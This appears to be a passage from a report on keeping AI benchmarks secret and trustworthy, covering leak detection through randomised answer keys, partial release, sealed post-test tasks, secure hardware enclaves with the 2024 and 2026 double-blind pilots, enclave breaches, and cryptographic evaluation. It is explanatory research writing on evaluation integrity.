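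An evaluator can also publish exact scores and correct them for luck afterwards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) do this for 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* and lower the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. Their method uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't correct for versions that a developer tested privately and never announced.

### Answer keys with an alarm

The measures described so far are meant to prevent or slow leaks. *CapBencher*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to detect them. The method gives each question several correct answers and puts only one, chosen at random, in the answer key.

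The matrix problem could ask for the number of quadruples plus either 0 or 1, with either choice accepted. Both 625243878951 and 625243878952 would then be correct, and the evaluator would toss a coin to decide which one went into the key. A model without access to the key can't predict the toss, so it would score at most 50% on average, however good it is at mathematics. If all 41 of Tier 4's private problems were changed this way, a model that solved every one without access to the key would match it 20 or 21 times on average, and would have only a 0.2% chance of matching it 30 times or more. A score that high would be strong evidence that the key had leaked.

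The researchers report that the method detected overfitting across a range of benchmarks, models and ways of training. On a set as small as Tier 4, it would miss a lot of overfitting. Even a model that could solve every problem would have to memorise nearly half the key to average 30 matches, and a weaker model would have to memorise more. The coin tosses also add noise, which makes the score of a model that solves 80% of the problems as imprecise as a score from a test with a sixth as many questions.

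An evaluator with a private set can avoid that last drawback by accepting both answers when it calculates the published score and separately counting how often the model's correct answers match the coin toss. FrontierMath's numerical answers would make this easy. Had Epoch given OpenAI a key with coin tosses in it, a later OpenAI model's matching well over half of them would have shown that it had learned from the key. But this check would not detect a developer training on problem statements from its logs and answers its own models had worked out, because the developer never receives the coin tosses in an API test.

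Canary strings, which mark a file so that developers can keep it out of training, take less effort but give much weaker protection. If a model can later recite the marker, the developer didn't filter out the file. The strings help cooperative companies avoid training on a file by accident, but they do nothing once someone copies a problem without the marker. Terminal-Bench has a canary string, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro still recalled the benchmark's hidden rules. A marker in every FrontierMath prompt would help a careful developer exclude stored prompts from training. It would also help a dishonest developer find them, but Epoch's standard instructions already make that easy.

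Evaluators can also change the questions. Truong and colleagues point out that a benchmark can generate new questions from templates so that no model sees the same one twice, which they consider especially useful for tests through an API. New questions have exposed overfitting in the past. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a 2024 study that tested models on new school arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K, an older public set. The accuracy of some models fell by up to 13% on the new problems.

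Few research-level problems come from a template. The matrix problem could, because an evaluator can replace 1000 with 1001 and get the new answer from the same power series. This change would help detect a model that had memorised the original answer, but not one that had learned the method from a leak. Many other problems concern one particular object and have no number to change. Where variants are possible, a mistake in the formula would affect all of them, and Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's original problems.

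### The case against private curation

Those errors are also the best argument against secrecy. They went largely unnoticed for about 18 months because almost nobody outside Epoch could read the problems. Outsiders do correct public tests, as they did with the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Corrections can change conclusions as well as scores. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of mistakes on the original GSM8K, but Cruz and Aji describe a cleaned-up version on which Llama made eight times as many as Claude.

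When test questions are secret, the public also has to trust the organisation that holds them, and some of the companies it tests may be its customers. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, note that Scale AI sells training data to developers whose models it ranks, including OpenAI. They worry that Scale could design tests that favour its clients. Even if Scale doesn't intend to do so, the same experts might write a client's training data and later judge its model. Maini works for DatologyAI, which prepares training data, so he has a commercial interest too.

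Bansal and Maini simulated the second risk with AI models in place of the experts. They trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 instructions and another on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies on 805 new queries. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the one trained on its own 51% of the time. The judges' preferences clearly differed, but with only two judges it's hard to separate bias from a real difference in quality.

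The experiment concerns matters of taste, whereas FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam grade against fixed answers, so overlap between training data and test questions is a more serious concern for them. Scale recruited expert reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam through its own platform, Outlier. A reviewer who also wrote training data there could unintentionally write questions similar to those in the exam.

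Bansal and Maini want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and to keep evaluation separate from the sale of data. ARC Prize has adopted some of this. It takes donations from AI companies but names every donor, gives sponsors no access to its unpublished tasks, and has an outside academic panel review its methods, though not each result.

### Releasing part of the test

Truong and colleagues think evaluators can answer most of these objections by keeping only the questions private and publishing what the test measures, how it is scored, and the evidence that it measures what it should. The example they follow is the SAT, the American college admissions test. Its publisher keeps the questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

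That would help outsiders judge whether FrontierMath measures anything useful, but it would not have uncovered the lost signs and off-by-one errors, which were in the questions and answers themselves. Finding those requires releasing some of the content. Sculley and colleagues mention the FACTS Grounding Leaderboard, which publishes half its test set. A much smaller sample can be enough to check an error rate. If Epoch had published 30 randomly chosen problems in 2024, about 13 would have been flawed, compared with the one or two expected from its own estimate of 1 in 20. Specialists would have needed days to check some of the 30, and Epoch would have given up nearly a tenth of the dataset, but it could have learned of the high error rate more than a year earlier.

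Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" that publishes its tasks only after the test. Experts submit tasks in secret, and a committee seals the chosen ones. Participants know the rules and computing limits in advance, but not the type of task. They commit to a final version of their model before anyone outside the committee sees a task. The organisers run every model with the same software, then publish the scoring code and the results along with the tasks.

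The organisers publish a hash of the encrypted file beforehand to prove that nobody altered the tasks. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the file changes, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. Epoch could use the same method today to show that it chose its held-out problems before it saw any scores.

Cruz and Aji's design removes most of the reward for leaks and selection, because nobody receives a score on the tasks until it is too late to use it. Outsiders can also look for errors, but only after the results are out. However, each exam needs new tasks, and a small set may favour some models by chance. Cruz and Aji have not run a pilot. First Proof is similar to their plan, although its participants know that they will have to prove theorems.

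The proposal works best for open-weight models, which the organisers can run themselves. With a closed model, they have to trust the developer not to change it during the exam or secretly pass the tasks to a different system. Cruz and Aji suggest asking some questions twice to catch inconsistent behaviour, but they acknowledge that this can't detect everything. They would report results for closed models separately, as less certain. The developer would still receive every task through its API, which matters less when the organisers are about to publish the tasks anyway.

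## Secure enclaves that hide the problems from the developer

Limits on testing and on published scores reduce what a developer can learn, but the developer still receives every problem used in a test. To avoid this, the evaluator would need the model's weights, which developers of closed models won't share. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Bucknall and colleagues find that current methods of outside testing are especially poor at protecting the evaluator's secrets.

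*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published research which found that researchers had sent 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through services that did not rule out training on them.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, the evaluator can put its problems there and the developer can put the model's weights there, without either seeing the other's data.

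### How a test in an enclave works

Suppose Epoch AI and a developer agree to test a closed model on the matrix problem in this way. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, either Epoch AI or the developer rents a machine from a cloud company and starts an enclave on it. Whichever party does this can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.

The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in main memory. It creates the key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, and no software can read the key. A cloud employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

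Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. According to a 2023 post by NVIDIA, its H100 was the first GPU to offer such protection. Data travels between the main processor and the H100 in encrypted form, and a hardware firewall blocks other access. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. NVIDIA considers that memory safe from "everyday physical attack tools".

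Encryption wouldn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending the problems to the developer, so both parties need to know which software is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it. The processor lists these hashes in an attestation report, which it signs with a private key derived from secret numbers burned into the chip at the factory. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

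Because a hash doesn't reveal what a program does, the source code has to be public, and compiling it has to produce the same file every time (a reproducible build). Epoch could then read the code, compile it and compare the hash with the one in the report. It could also leave this check to others, since one honest person who got a different hash would expose a substituted program. The processor's firmware is closed, so both parties have to trust Intel or AMD for that part.

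Epoch and the developer each check the report before sending anything. Each supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. Each party ties its encrypted connection to that key so that its data goes to the enclave it checked.

The developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, so the developer can black out parts of it if a tool confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of the listed functions can send data out of the enclave. Epoch can hide parts of its grading code under the same rule. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the model on the problem, compares its answer with the correct one, 625243878951, releases the result to whichever party they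 agreed on, and shuts down.

### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. OpenMined's program PySyft handled the submission and approval of code.

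Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither had a secret to protect. The researcher running the test could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

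The 2026 pilot used real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and Trask and colleagues describe it in a technical paper. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, again with PySyft. It is a generation older than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led the February comparison on Humanity's Last Exam.

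MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, supplied prompts from its safety benchmark AILuminate that it had held in reserve and no model had ever processed. The prompts test whether a model will help with things like weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

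Trask and colleagues give no scores, number of prompts, running time or cost. They don't compare the results with an ordinary API test, which would have shown whether the model behaves the same way in an enclave. The pilot therefore shows only that a proprietary model can run in an enclave on another organisation's private prompts. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles to further tests, ahead of computing.

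### Google's roles in the pilot

The security argument depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not working together against the people using the enclave. In this pilot, Google operated the cloud, owned the model and wrote the software that ran it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore relied on Google for much of the evidence that Google could not read their prompts.

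The evaluators also could not inspect all the code. Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary functions, and Trask and colleagues decided that replacing them with open ones would take too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted that the approved list therefore did not cover all the code in the enclave. The evaluators could not reproduce the operating system's build either, because building it requires private signing keys, although its source code is public and outsiders have validated the build process.

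A dishonest Google might therefore not have needed help from Intel or NVIDIA. It could have used code that nobody else could read to copy the prompts, or vouched for software other than what was running. Nothing suggests that it did either, and both would have been deliberate fraud involving signed software. The pilot protected the prompts well against accidental use in training, but much less well against a developer determined to read them.

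Evaluators could close part of this gap by renting the machine from a company with no stake in the score and checking the chip makers' signatures themselves. The 2024 trial used another company's cloud, but it involved nothing that needed protecting. Developers may accept this arrangement, since Anthropic already lets Amazon and Google run its models in their clouds.

### Flaws in the hardware and software

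Even with an independent operator, the enclave itself could have flaws. In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues acknowledge that earlier enclaves had several kinds of vulnerability, some of which leaked data through side effects of a computation. They argue that finding these flaws helped the technology mature. GPU enclaves are newer and were still in public testing at the time of the trial. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, its signature on an attestation report would no longer prove anything. Physical attacks are also a greater concern when the cloud operator is the suspect, because the machines are in its buildings.

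In November 2026, several failures came from the software in and around enclaves. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews breaches at companies that run models in enclaves so that customers don't have to trust them with prompts. A security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, which First Proof used to screen its problems, then disconnected three hosting companies. One of them was apparently Phala, which runs all its models in enclaves. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

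At another of these companies, NEAR AI, attackers exploited a flaw in the software inside the enclave. Attestation shows which program is running, but that program can still have a flaw that lets data out. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these companies use. Volunteers also check it, but four of their reviews, including one by Miller, missed a weakness in a third company's system.

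Evaluators could also plant secrets, such as a fake password, in a few test prompts. If someone stole the prompts from a developer's logs and tried the password, the evaluators might detect the theft. They wouldn't detect training on the prompts this way, because training doesn't require anyone to try the password.

### The cost in speed

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from using an enclave at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's 2023 post. In that post, NVIDIA explains that the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, but gives no percentage. The figure may come from Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024), a September summary of speed tests that includes it. In a longer October report, *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the researchers raised the figure to 7% for most queries. Several of them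 work for Phala, so they have an interest in a low number.

They measured how much more slowly three open models generated text on one GPU, handling one request at a time:

| Model | Parameters | Slowdown on an H100 | Slowdown on the newer H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | None | 2.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the slowdown shrinks as models grow. Their 70-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for this, because it produced only 2.5 tokens a second on the H100. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 35 gigabytes, and the chip can read 3,900 gigabytes a second, so in theory it could produce about 110 tokens a second. For the two smaller models, the enclave added between 0.5 and 0.7 milliseconds per token. A delay of that size is negligible when each token takes 400 milliseconds,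 but at full speed it would slow the large model by 6% or 7%.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a newer figure of 98% of normal performance. The difference between these estimates hardly matters for FrontierMath. A model that generates 100 tokens a second would take 1 hour and 50 minutes to generate 660,000 tokens, and a 7% slowdown would add about eight minutes.

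### Cryptography instead of trusted hardware

Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, built a platform that supports five ways of running a private test. They timed three of them. The table gives their results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on a test of 5,153 samples:

| Who runs the test | Who can read the other side's secret | Time per sample | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
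| The developer, through an API | The developer reads the problems | Not timed | Not measured |
| The evaluator | The evaluator reads the weights | Not timed | Not measured |
| A trusted third party | The third party reads both | 0.053 s | 26 GB |
| An enclave | Nobody, if the enclave is secure | 0.054 s | 26 GB |
| Both parties, using cryptography | Nobody, but both know the model's architecture | 12.3 s | 199,000 GB |

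The enclave was about 1% slower than the third party's unprotected machine. The cryptographic method, called secure multi-party computation, took about 230 times as long.

In a simple version of this method, a party splits each secret number into two random-looking parts, such as 52 and −45 for the number 7. Each of two machines gets one part, which reveals nothing without the other. To add two secret numbers, each machine adds the parts it holds. To multiply them, the machines must also exchange random-looking messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. At the end, the machines combine their parts to reveal only the result. Nobody has to trust a chip maker or a cloud company, although the fastest systems assume that both parties follow the protocol.

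The data traffic rules this method out for FrontierMath at present. Rajore and colleagues used samples of 100 tokens, and each sample required about 39 gigabytes of messages. At the same rate, one FrontierMath attempt of a million tokens would need almost 400,000 gigabytes, even for a model with only 7 billion parameters.

### What a FrontierMath test would need

The strongest models don't fit on one GPU. Storing a trillion parameters at one byte each takes at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory to work on a problem. NVIDIA's H100 enclaves supported only one GPU at a time when they became generally available. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves that span many machines as their next step. The links between the chips would need encryption too, and Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of traffic between GPUs could reveal information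 about the model. Google Cloud now hosts Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service for private AI processing, on enclaves that use NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs.

The slowdown on long runs is also unknown. Zhu and colleagues tested sequences of up to 1,500 tokens, and a FrontierMath attempt can be more than 600 times as long. Their results suggest that longer sequences don't increase the slowdown. But a model keeps working data for every token it has read or written, and if that data no longer fits on the GPU, it has to move through the encrypted channel to main memory. NVIDIA measured this channel's speed at roughly 4 gigabytes a second in 2023.

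The model's Python programs also contain parts of the problem, so they have to stay where the developer can't read them. The model writes these programs during the test, so nobody can approve them in advance. They would need a separate compartment in the enclave, with no network connection and no access to the weights. Otherwise a program could print some of the weights, and Epoch would receive them with the results. Web search would have to be off, but the model could consult an offline collection of papers, as in FrontierMath Erdős.

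Grading would be simpler than in the pilot because Epoch's script only has to compare numbers, whereas AVERI's staff had to judge the responses. Epoch would probably also want the full transcripts, because it uses them to find errors in its problems. But developers often hide part of a model's reasoning from API customers, so they might allow only the final answers to leave the enclave.

An enclave would also have helped with the audit of FrontierMath. Rajore and colleagues point out that the parties can run any agreed check on a private test, not just an exam. In an enclave, a closed model could have read the statements, answers and worked solutions and reported the errors to Epoch without its developer receiving the withheld solutions.

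They also propose that a benchmark's owner let an outside auditor inspect a random sample. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every problem, which keeps the problem hidden but prevents anyone from changing it later without detection. The auditor then picks some problems at random and gets the keys to reveal them. With errors in 42% of the problems, ten chosen at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of all being sound. In an enclave, the software can also confirm that the test uses the committed problems.

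An enclave can't undo earlier exposure, so it would be most valuable for new problems. Even with an enclave, a developer could choose between versions of a model by their total scores, unless the evaluator limited how many versions it tested.

### What developers have committed to

No developer appears to have committed to double-blind tests of its strongest models. Isaac and colleagues say they hope the pilot will lead to wider use in the industry, but don't promise that Google will test a larger Gemini model this way. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but an evaluator with such access may still have to show the developer its questions.

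Some organisations that hold private tests are taking an interest in confidential evaluation. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, co-hosted a workshop in May 2026 on verifying claims about AI systems, including through confidential outside evaluations. More than 100 researchers and engineers took part, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

A commercial product may bring enclaves to the strongest models sooner than special agreements with evaluators. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which means running its models in enclaves so that it can't read customers' prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on the technique. With such a service, Epoch could check an attestation report and then send its problems through an API, and the weights would never leave the developer's control.

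However, private inference conflicts with some of the developers' checks for misuse. Anthropic, for example, searches for attacks spread over many requests, and it would have to run that search inside the enclave or exempt evaluators from it. Epoch would also need to know what the attested software does, so the developer would have to publish the software's code or let someone Epoch trusts inspect it.
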